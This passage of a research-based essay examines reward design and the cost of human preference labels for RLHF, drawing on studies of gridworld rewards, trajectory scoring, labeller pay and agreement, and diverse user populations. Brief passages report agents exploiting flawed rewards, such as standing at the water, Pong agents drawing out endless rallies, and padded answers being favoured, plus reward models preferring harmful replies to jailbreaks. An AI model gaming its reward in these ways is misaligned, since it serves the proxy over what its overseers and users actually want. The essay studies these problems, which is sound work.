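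A participant could meet this criterion just by choosing badly, without having fitted the reward to any algorithm. When Booth and colleagues compared averages across the three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfitted. In one of the larger mistakes, a participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 under DDQN, then submitted one that scored 1,031. The results are good evidence that people often discard a better reward than the one they keep, but weaker evidence that they do so because they have tailored the reward to their algorithm.

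### Ranking states when training adds up rewards

The participants spoke aloud as they worked, and 83% described ranking the states. In this ranking, being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and gets 1, being both is worst and gets −1, and the other two states get values in between. But training maximises the sum of rewards over an episode, so the agent may collect more reward by staying in a fairly good state for 200 steps than by returning to an excellent state that it has to keep leaving.

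The reward [−1, 0.8, 0.9, 1] ranks the four states sensibly. Suppose that the food and water are six steps apart, that the agent has just drunk, and that each reward depends on the agent's condition after its action. Ignore discounting, and assume for now that thirst never returns on the walk to the food. Once the agent starts eating, thirst returns with a probability of 10% at each step, so it eats ten times on average. One round trip then looks like this:

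| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food, hungry only | 6 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Eating, neither hungry nor thirsty | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Eating as thirst returns, thirsty only | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 6 | −1 | −6 |
| Drinking, hungry only | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Whole trip | 23 | 0.41 on average | 9.5 |

Under this reward, an agent earns more if it never eats. An agent that stays at the water and drinks at every step is almost always hungry but not thirsty. Even if thirst returns immediately after one drink in ten, the agent earns 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62 per step, or 124 points over 200 steps, compared with about 83 for the intended behaviour. If thirst can also return on the walk to the food, and the agent turns back whenever it does, the round trip earns only 0.27 per step.

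The same arithmetic explains one of the rewards from the study, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. Allowing for thirst on the way to the food, the round trip earns about 0.62 per step when the food and water are three steps apart, while constant drinking earns at most 0.5. When they are nine steps apart, the round trip earns 0.39 and drinking earns at least 0.44. Booth and colleagues likewise found that the reward was valid for adjacent corners, but that for opposite corners its best policy kept the agent hungry and not thirsty. The participant who wrote it had said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect points at the water instead of looking for food.

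Only 30% of the participants mentioned how rewards accumulate, and Booth and colleagues concluded that neglecting this was the main cause of invalid rewards. Neglecting accumulation can certainly make a reward invalid, but their evidence for how much it mattered comes from transcripts. About 25 participants ranked the states and only 16 submitted invalid rewards, so at least nine of those who ranked the states still submitted valid ones. A direct test would have some designers add up the rewards for a few example trajectories before submitting, and compare their failure rate with everyone else's.

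### How far a gridworld result reaches

Hungry Thirsty is about as easy as reward design gets. The designer chooses four numbers, everyone knows the objective, and agents train in minutes. If people who have studied the subject fail half the time here, there is little reason to expect them to do better with eight weights and an objective that nobody has written down.

But the 53% failure rate probably does not apply to professional work. The participants had an hour, while a team building a robot may have months and colleagues who check the reward. The $10 bonus went to the ten participants whose agents performed best, and did not require a reward valid in every layout. Anyone could also have submitted [0, 0, 1, 1] and passed the validity test with a suitable discount factor. The 53% therefore measures the harm from unnecessary shaping, whereas harder tasks may require some shaping. Booth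 and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied only one domain, and that in many others even specifying the measure of success is difficult.

Some evidence comes from a richer task, Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates to set eight reward weights for this task. A control group of five could check the total reward their weights gave to example video clips. Agents trained on this group's final rewards landed on the target in 20% of trials on average, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. If that error is across the five participants, one of them probably wrote a reward that nearly always worked, and the other four wrote rewards that almost never did.

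The simulator's default reward succeeded every time, so good weights existed, but most of the control group didn't find them. No one in the group could train an agent before submitting, so the result shows how bad an expert's untested reward can be. This is a reason to use trial and error, but also a reason to be cautious about it.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

If designers only get a reward right for the situations they have tried, a robot should not take that reward literally in new situations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues based *inverse reward design* on this idea in 2017. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, illustrated it with a self-driving car whose designer worked in clear weather and forgot to specify that the car should slow down on wet roads.

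The method treats the written reward as evidence about the intended objective. It assumes that the designer tried to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the environments they considered, and usually came close. If θ is a possible version of the intended objective, the probability that the designer writes reward w for environment M is

P(w | θ, M) ∝ exp(β × score under θ of the behaviour that w produces in M)

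where β represents how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then turns the written reward into a probability for each possible θ. Suppose that one version of the objective penalises speed on wet roads and another does not. On dry roads, both give every behaviour the same score, so the written reward is no evidence for either. A car that started with even odds between them still has even odds when it starts to rain, and if it plans cautiously it slows down.

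Inverse reward design starts from a finished reward, so it does not save the designer any work. It may reduce the damage from an undetected error, but it takes more computation because the program has to work out the best behaviour for many candidate rewards. In practice, it uses a random sample of these rewards.

Ratner and colleagues used the same idea to make rewards easier to write. When a designer tunes one reward for several environments at once, a change that fixes the behaviour in one often breaks it in another. In their method, *independent reward design*, the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and a program finds the objectives that best explain all of them. They tested it with 30 online crowdworkers on grid worlds and 60 on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. On average, participants took 51.4% less time than when they wrote a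 single reward for all the environments. In new environments, the resulting rewards also led to 69.8% less *regret*, which is the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. Applying inverse reward design to the single reward also reduced regret, but not as much as independent reward design did.

Part of this advantage came from the choice of environments. In follow-up experiments on a wider range of grid worlds, Ratner and colleagues found average reductions of 25.7% in time and 43.6% in regret. The two methods performed about equally when each environment contained all five types of terrain or only two of them. With three, seven or nine environments instead of five, the difference in time was not statistically significant.

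The participants also had an easier job than a real designer. They saw the target path and moved sliders until the robot followed it. A planner computed each new path, so they did not have to wait for training. The time savings therefore apply to finding weights for behaviour that someone else has already chosen, not to deciding how much room a robot should leave around a vase.

Both methods also assume that designers' mistakes are random. Ranking states is a systematic mistake, and a designer who does not check the resulting behaviour will repeat it in every environment. Given the reward [−1, 0.8, 0.9, 1], the program would infer that the designer wants the agent to stand at the water. Booth and colleagues suggested studying such errors and building them into the inference.

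### Scoring a reward before training

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a way to check a reward without training an agent on it. A person ranks a set of trajectories from best to worst. A program computes the return of each trajectory under the proposed reward and compares the two rankings. If there are no ties, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* is

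(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The coefficient is again Kendall's tau, corrected for ties. In a driving example, Muslimani and colleagues gave a successful trip a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. Driving with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. These four cases form six pairs, and the reward orders the other five correctly, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient if the trajectories start from the same situation.

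The coefficient is well suited to catching the mistake that Booth and colleagues identified, because it compares sums over whole trajectories. A designer who had written [−1, 0.8, 0.9, 1] would see, without training an agent, that constant drinking outscored a full round trip. However, every pair counts equally, so ranking a crash above a parked car lowers the coefficient no more than misordering two nearly identical trips. The coefficient also misses any error that doesn't show up in the chosen trajectories.

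Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards and a ranking of 12 trajectories, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. Adding a chart of the rankings raised this to 95%. With the coefficient, their ratings of mental workload fell from 3.19 to below 2 on a seven-point scale. The average time also fell, from 11 minutes to between five and seven, but the difference was not statistically significant and the times exclude ranking the trajectories.

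This test was favourable because the researchers used the task's own measure of success both to produce the ranking and to decide which reward was better. The participants were in effect seeing a score derived from the answer, and a real expert's ranking would be less reliable.

The Lunar Lander study was harder, because one researcher judged 148 pairs of video clips by eye and the participants had to set the weights themselves. The six people who saw the coefficient wrote rewards that led to landings on the target in 63% of trials, compared with 20% for the control group, and they reported a 30% lower workload. Muslimani and colleagues called the difference in landings statistically significant, but in groups this small, one or two people could change the result considerably.

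Participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the coefficient, only slightly fewer than the 50 times without it. The coefficient probably saves more by replacing training runs. The researchers trained five agents to evaluate each final reward, and doing that after each of 44 adjustments would take 220 runs. Neither study measured this saving, because neither included a group that trained agents while adjusting its weights.

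Because the tuning still took so much effort, Muslimani and colleagues also had a program choose the weights. It maximised a smoothed version of the coefficient on the 148 judgements, and agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the target in 70% of trials. Fitting the same judgements with the usual Bradley–Terry method gave 50%, though the difference was not statistically significant. The program did about as well as the practitioners guided by the coefficient, and it made the 44 adjustments unnecessary. A designer still had to supply the reward's eight terms, and someone had to label the clips.

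## What a labelled preference dataset costs

One researcher labelled all 148 pairs of clips in the Lunar Lander study. Training a language model with RLHF can take more than a million comparisons, and the developer has to pay people to make them. The bill for their time is

comparisons × labels per comparison × hours per label × hourly pay

Instructions and quality checks cost extra, and the developer pays again for each new round of collection.

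Suppose a developer wants 100,000 comparisons with three labels each, and a labeller needs three minutes to read two answers and choose one. The work takes 900,000 minutes, or 15,000 hours. That costs $300,000 at $20 an hour, or $1 per label, and $1.5 million at $100 an hour, or $5 per label. Changing one or two of the other factors can matter as much as changing the pay:

| Plan | Hours | At $20 an hour | At $100 an hour |
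|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 comparisons, three labels each, three minutes a label | 15,000 | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
| The same with one label each | 5,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| The same with three labels each, one minute a label | 5,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Fourteen rounds of 100,000 comparisons, one label each, three minutes a label | 70,000 | $1.4 million | $7 million |

The buyer partly decides how long each label takes. A contractor interviewed for Bianet's *Humans in the machine* described a client that sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. Cutting the time from three minutes to one would nominally save two thirds of the budget, but a labeller who cannot finish reading both answers may choose by their length or opening lines.

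### From 700 labels to 1.4 million

Christiano and colleagues needed only 700 comparisons per task for simulated robots. Each Atari game took 5,500 comparisons, or roughly five hours of one person's time. At the US minimum wage, the researchers put the cost of those five hours at about $36, which is less than a cent per label. Labels were this cheap because anyone could judge a clip of one or two seconds almost immediately.

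Text takes longer to judge. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Labellers spent thousands of hours on the training comparisons, and the paper describes the process as expensive compared with earlier work.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used the same approach to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking several answers at once saves labour, because the labeller reads the prompt only once. Ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the dataset contains between 198,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

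These comparisons overlap. A labeller who ranks A above B and B above C has implied that A is better than C. A ranking of nine answers produces 36 pairs but carries no more information than about 18 independent yes-or-no choices. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together and trained on them as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. A dataset can therefore contain more comparisons than the number of independent judgements the developer paid for.

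Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models (*Llama 2*, 2023). Annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two answers and marked how much better it was. The conversations averaged almost four turns. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a preference between two conversational answers costs $1.30 to $1.55. At that rate, the annotators' pay would total $1.8 million to $2.2 million.

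Comparable counts for the newest models are hard to find. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no open model as of 2026 comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer series contains the largest recent human preference datasets released for models. The balance between human and AI-generated preferences in the latest models is also unknown, according to the textbook.

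### Pay and spending in 2026

Most published pay figures come from companies that sell human data. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish news article, cites figures from Mercor, which recruits professionals to work for AI laboratories. Mercor put the industry's average pay for AI training work at $31 an hour, with simple tasks at $12 to $25. Its own average was $111, and it advertised $110 to $250 for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The 15,000 hours in the example would cost $465,000 at $31 an hour, $1.7 million at $111 and $6 million at $400.

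Labellers may earn less than the advertised pay. Dagens PS cites a company that promised Swedish-speaking labellers at least €26 an hour, but workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3.

Buyers also pay more than the workers receive. Mercor said it paid workers over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and its gross revenue passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June. If both figures describe the same period, its clients paid about $1.37 for each dollar workers received.

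Estimates of total spending are less reliable. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) estimates that each major laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year. Lu attributed the figure to a *TIME* investigation, but he was writing for a recruiting company with an interest in a large market. Mercor's revenue does make spending on that scale plausible.

Much of this money pays for work other than preference labelling. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) describes a Mercor project in which a writer and several hundred others wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. At Mercor's average pay, a three-hour task costs $333, so 1,000 of them cost more than the 300,000 ordinary labels in the $20-an-hour example. High expert pay and billion-dollar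 budgets show that human data as a whole is expensive, but they are weak evidence of what it costs to ask someone which of two answers is better.

### What a second and third opinion buy

Labellers make mistakes, so a developer may buy several labels for each comparison and keep the majority's choice. If each label is right with probability p and the errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

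p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 0.73 this is 0.82, so tripling the cost buys nine percentage points. Five labels would raise it to 0.87.

Labellers in several large projects agreed with each other about 73% of the time, although agreement varies with the task. It was lower in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where people chose the best of four texts and random guesses would have agreed 25% of the time. It was higher in *TaP* (2025), which measured agreement on 300 randomly selected samples.

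| Project | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers with each other, four choices | About 60% |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers with hired labellers, four choices | 38% for sentiment, 46% for summaries |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers with each other | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73% |
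| Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers who produced the training data | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers hired separately | 77.3% |
| *TaP* | Human annotators with each other | Nearly 80% |

Labellers can be right more often than they agree. Assume that one answer in each pair really is better, and that two labellers each pick it 84% of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. So 73% agreement is compatible with labels that are right 84% of the time. A majority vote of three such labellers would be right 93% of the time.

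Stiennon and colleagues measured the benefit of extra labels. On comparisons with enough shared labels, a single label agreed with the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and a majority of three agreed 77% of the time. Tripling the labelling cost therefore raised agreement by five points, but it may have raised accuracy by more, because the researchers made mistakes too. If labellers and researchers are all right 83% of the time, a majority of three labellers is right 92% of the time but agrees with a researcher only 78% of the time, which is close to the measured 77%.

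This calculation assumes that labellers' errors are independent. If most labellers prefer the longer answer whether or not it is better, a majority vote repeats their mistake. High agreement can be a sign of such a shortcut. In the InstructGPT project, the separately hired labellers agreed with each other more often than the others did, although they had not taken the screening test that the others had to pass. Some disagreement also reflects differences in what people want, which extra labels will not remove.

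In practice, both teams usually bought one label per comparison, Ouyang and colleagues to save money and Stiennon and colleagues to get through more comparisons. A reward model learns from many similar comparisons, so random mistakes partly cancel out, but the mistaken labels still use up part of the budget. Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on artificial labels that followed the game's score exactly. On most Atari games, agents trained on human labels did as well as or slightly worse than agents trained on the same number of artificial labels, and often only about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer artificial labels.

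Buying more comparisons also has diminishing returns. Stiennon and colleagues found that, between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. If that trend continued, gaining another five points would take about 1.5 million comparisons in total. Doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8 points, so a developer can partly replace labels with computation. Meta's researchers found that accuracy was still rising when they had used all their data, which suggests that a developer can keep buying small improvements for a long time.

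A developer can also discard doubtful labels, but this raises the cost of each label kept. If a fifth are discarded, a $1 label effectively costs $1.25. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic kept a comparison only if the crowdworker expressed more than the weakest available preference, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025). Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering generally made their reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than others but still better to keep, and excluding the workers who agreed least with the researchers did not help.

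### Instructions and checks

An earlier project had produced summaries that its labellers rated highly but its researchers thought were fairly poor. To avoid repeating this, Stiennon and colleagues compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labellers, discussed disagreements with them and wrote instructions for a larger group. New labellers completed paid training, and only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough were kept. For each comparison, labellers wrote down what they thought each summary meant before seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities but took extra time.

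The checks continued throughout the project. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so part of the labelling budget went on measuring agreement between labellers. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons, answered questions from labellers in a chat room, held office hours and dismissed the lowest-performing workers. They also built their own website for the labelling.

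Some of this work is hard to delegate. Rechecking 1% of the 300,000 labels in the example, at three minutes each, would take researchers 150 hours, or almost four working weeks. Discussion can be worth the time, since Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other on about 95% of the comparisons they had talked through. Longer tasks may need even closer checking. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second labeller often wrote detailed feedback on the first labeller's work, and the first could reply, so the developer paid two people for one piece of work.

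Developers who hire a vendor still have to do much of this. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the typical $500,000 contract runs about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyer and vendor agree on the instructions, use the first weeks to correct misunderstandings, and hope to see the data improve the model by week four or five. A team that has not built its training and evaluation tools may not be able to identify problems in a batch before the next one arrives.

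### Why labels go out of date

A reward model learns from answers that a particular policy produced. Training then changes the policy, so the reward model has to score answers unlike those people labelled. This is an example of *distribution shift*.

Suppose an early chatbot usually gives answers that are too short to be useful. Labellers choose the longer answer in most pairs, so the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. After some training, every answer is long enough and the longest ones are padded. People would now choose the shorter answer, but the reward model was trained on almost no padded answers and still gives them high scores. The old labels were correct for the answers people saw, but they contain little information about the new ones.

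Christiano and colleagues tested a reward model trained only on labels collected at the start of training. It captured only part of the goal, and agents trained on it sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, a simple tennis game, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so they repeated the same sequence of shots in extremely long rallies.

Meta dealt with the problem by collecting labels in weekly batches. *Llama 2* explains that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when it scores answers from a newer policy, so before each new round of tuning, Meta collected preferences on answers from the latest models. It trained five successive versions with RLHF and bought 14 batches of comparisons. The batches averaged about 101,000 comparisons each, as many as the example at the start of this section contains in total.

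Each new batch of labels can add to the old data instead of replacing it. Stiennon and colleagues trained every new reward model on all the labels collected so far. Meta's researchers also kept public datasets of answers from other models in the mixture, because they saw no sign that these did harm. Fewer new labels may also be needed as training goes on. Christiano and colleagues halved the rate of labelling whenever the total amount of training doubled, so the second million steps need about as many labels as the next two million. The cost of keeping the reward model up to date therefore grows much more slowly than the amount of training.

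However, later labels may be less informative, even though the buyer still pays annotators to read two answers for each one. As the policy improves, both answers in a pair are more likely to be good, and people find it harder to choose. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted the annotators' choice 80.7% of the time when they called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when they called it negligibly better or were unsure.

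Repeat collection is also difficult to schedule. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, and that buyers have to reserve mathematics and coding annotators weeks in advance. If a new model is late, the buyer may have to accept labels on answers from an old one. Lambert thought developers had probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that they never used in their final models.

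### Labels compared with computation

Labels may still be cheap compared with the computation that goes into a large model. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their data and all their training runs together cost a fraction of what GPT-3, the model they started from, had cost. The reinforcement learning stage of their largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second. The labels also led to a large improvement, since people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

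This argument is good for a company that has just paid to train a large model from scratch, but weaker for a team that starts from an existing model and pays only for the reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days for their 6.7-billion-parameter model, which would cost roughly $15,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Even 2,000 hours of labelling at $20 an hour would cost more, at $40,000. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, the labels cost about $36 and the computation about $25. Because these amounts were similar, they concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, as computation would soon make up most of the cost.

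### Ways to need fewer labels

*Active selection* means choosing the comparisons expected to improve the reward model most. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the labels and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

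One reason may be that the pairs that confuse a reward model often confuse people as well. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, found that clips selected in this way often looked identical to users, for example when they differed only slightly in a robot's joint positions. Even when a question is well chosen, an unreliable answer can provide very little information. A yes-or-no answer that is right 84% of the time carries at most 0.37 bits, while one that is right 55% of the time carries at most 0.007, about a fiftieth as much. Hejna and Sadigh let users skip difficult pairs and included more pairs chosen at random.

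They saved far more labels by reusing data from other tasks. Learning to open a window should help a reward model learn to recognise an opened door, since both involve reaching for an object and moving it. Their method looks for a starting point from which the reward model can learn a new task quickly. Let ψ be the reward model's parameters and L(ψ, Dᵢ) its error in predicting the labels Dᵢ for task i. One step of learning on that task gives

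ψᵢ′ = ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ)

where α is the size of the step. Pre-training chooses ψ to make the total error *after* this step, the sum of L(ψᵢ′, Dᵢ) over all earlier tasks, as small as possible. When people label a new task, the program starts from ψ and takes a few such steps on their labels. It returns to ψ and repeats the process with all the labels so far whenever new ones arrive.

Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained on ten simulated robot tasks and tested their method on six new ones, such as closing a door or opening a drawer. An earlier method, PEBBLE, had needed up to 50,000 labels for some tasks of this kind. Their method generally did as well with a twentieth as many labels, and its success rate was near 100% on almost all of the tasks. At five seconds a label, going from 50,000 labels to 2,500 would cut the work from 69 hours to three and a half. In three tasks, halving the number of labels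 again made little difference.

Those results used artificial labels that followed each task's true reward, so they contained no mistakes. Hejna and Sadigh also trained agents on four simpler or similar tasks using far fewer labels, given by real people. Their method generally learned more from this feedback than PEBBLE did. They also trained policies in simulation on artificial labels, then tested them on a real robot arm. Their policies brought the arm to within about 6 centimetres of its target on average, compared with 10 to 13 centimetres for PEBBLE.

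Pre-training can also be a disadvantage. In the door-closing task with real people, PEBBLE made progress, probably because a robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it. The pre-trained reward model instead rewarded the robot for first taking hold of the handle, as in its pre-training tasks. Hejna and Sadigh expected starting from scratch to work better for a task very different from the earlier ones.

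The twentyfold saving also leaves out the labels for the ten earlier tasks. These were free only because a program could generate them from each task's reward function. A team without such reward functions would need another source of labels, and if it paid people for them, it would save money only after reusing the data on enough new tasks.

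## Why new user populations need new rewards or new labels

A reward model can predict its labellers' choices perfectly and still be wrong for a different group of users. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people want a secular reply, and others want one that affirms their faith. Suppose that 60% of a developer's labellers prefer the secular reply, A, and 40% prefer the religious one, B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward that fits these labels is

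r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

A policy that maximises this reward gives everyone A. The developer then launches the chatbot in a country where 70% of people prefer B. The reward difference between A and B that fits their choices is ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.85, so the old reward ranks the replies in the wrong order, and 70% of the new users get the reply they like less. More labels from the original population would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise.

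A developer who mixes new labels into the old ones needs many of them, because B overtakes A only when more than a third of all the labels come from the new country. If the two populations disagreed like this throughout a dataset the size of Meta's, which has 1.4 million comparisons, the developer would need over 700,000 new comparisons. Fitting a separate reward for the new country takes far fewer labels, since 25 would identify its majority choice for this pair about 98% of the time. But a chatbot answers an enormous range of questions, and the developer does not know in advance which ones the two populations disagree about.

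Even with a correct reward for each country, many people get a reply they don't prefer. If the countries are the same size, giving everyone reply B satisfies 55% of users, and giving each country its majority's choice satisfies 65%. To do better, the chatbot needs information about the individual user.

### What a reward model learns from people who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. The labeller's identity is usually hidden, because the model receives two replies and a choice but not who made it. A 60–40 split in favour of A therefore produces a reward difference of 0.41 whether every labeller leans slightly towards A or the labellers form two camps with firm, opposite views.

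Their main example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from hearing about the grant and 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning it then has an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model scores mentioning it lower by ln 4, or 1.39.

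If the low-income students gained only 2 points, the average would be −0.4 and the chatbot would do better to leave the grant out. The labels would be the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also found that the reward model will generally rank the answers correctly if the hidden differences act like random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every answer.

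With more than two answers, a reward fitted in the usual way ranks them by their *Borda count*, which is a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a labeller prefers it to another answer, assuming that labellers compare all pairs equally often. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Beats the other answers | Borda count |
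|---|---|---|
| A | B 60% of the time, C 60% | 0.6 |
| B | A 40% of the time, C 100% | 0.7 |
| C | A 40% of the time, B 0% | 0.2 |

The reward model ranks B first, although 60% of labellers prefer A to B. If the developer had left out C, A would have ranked first. A reward learned from a mixed population therefore depends both on who the labellers were and on which other answers the developer showed them. Labellers can also get their favourite answer ranked first by lying. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

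Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but didn't give the model the criterion behind each label. When they trained the model on only one kind of label, the text explained at least 77% of the variation in its scores. When they trained it on both, the text explained only 53%, which correctly indicated that the model lacked information about which criterion each labeller had used.

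They also tested replies to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply for 25% of these prompts. Scoring each reply by the bottom of its predicted range cut this to 13% with their better version, but accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. A developer can use the method to detect that people disagree about an answer, but someone still has to find out which users want which answer.

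### When old labels can be reused

A new population does not always require starting again. Write user u's reward for behaviour x as

r_u(x) = w_u · φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

where φ(x) is a list of features of the behaviour and w_u contains the weights this user puts on them. For the salary agent, the features might be the raise and the number of counter-offers. If users differ only in their weights, the old labels remain useful for learning to measure the features, and a new user only has to reveal the weights.

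Suppose a new user would give up somewhere between £0 and £1,600 of salary to avoid one counter-offer. The program can halve that range by asking whether they prefer £5,000 after one counter-offer or £5,800 after two. Four accurate answers to questions like this narrow the range to £100. People make mistakes when they answer, so the program would need more questions, but how many depends on the number of weights, not the size of the original dataset.

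Now suppose the new users also care whether the agent addresses the manager formally. Two transcripts with the same raise and number of counter-offers have identical features, so they get the same reward whatever the weights, even if only one is formal. Someone has to add formality to the features before more comparisons can help, and learning to measure it may require new labelled examples.

A neural network learns its features during training, so a developer cannot simply read a list of them to see whether formality is included. The developer can instead collect a small sample of labels from the new group, refit only the weights on the existing features, and test the result on more of the group's labels. If the predictions are still much worse than people's own consistency would allow, the network probably lacks a feature that matters.

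*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) similarly reuses old labels. Its method represents a new user as a mixture of earlier users and selects the questions expected to reveal the most about which of them the new user resembles. The new user answers only a few questions, but the method depends on the earlier users' tastes covering those of the new user.

The same distinction applies to hand-written rewards. In an experiment by Kwon and colleagues, an agent decides whether to accept another player's proposal to split some money. One set of simulated users rejects anything below 30% of the total, and another rejects anything below 60%. The designer can adapt a hand-written reward for the first group to the second by changing one number. Users who reject everything except an equal split need a different rule, though still a short one.

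Changing a weight in the reward function still means training and checking the agent again. Adding a missing term takes more work, since the designer has to discover what else the new users care about, define it and find a way to measure it. Counting counter-offers is easy, but recognising excessive informality in a conversation may require a trained model. The claim by Kwon and colleagues that new users require redesign or new data therefore holds best when features are missing, and exaggerates the work when only the weights differ.

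### Whose preferences the datasets contain

How often features are missing depends partly on who supplied the original labels. About 40 contractors labelled the data for InstructGPT. Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless replies came from 115 people. Two later projects recruited more widely. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected ratings from people born in 75 countries, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues built Community Alignment with labellers in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang, Milli and colleagues compared the three public datasets:

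| | Anthropic | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Labellers | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Identifies who gave each label | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per labeller | Unknown | 19 | 67 |

Without labeller identities, a developer cannot reweight old labels to match a new population, even if the right people are somewhere in the data.

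PRISM's participants described themselves and how they wanted an AI system to behave. They then held up to six conversations, some on any subject they liked and others about their values or something controversial in their community. For each opening message, they rated replies from up to four of 21 language models and continued with the one they rated highest. Their pay, at £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes each, totals about £15,750, or 23p for each of the 68,371 ratings, excluding platform fees and the researchers' time. Labels from a broad sample can therefore be inexpensive, although everyone in this sample spoke English.

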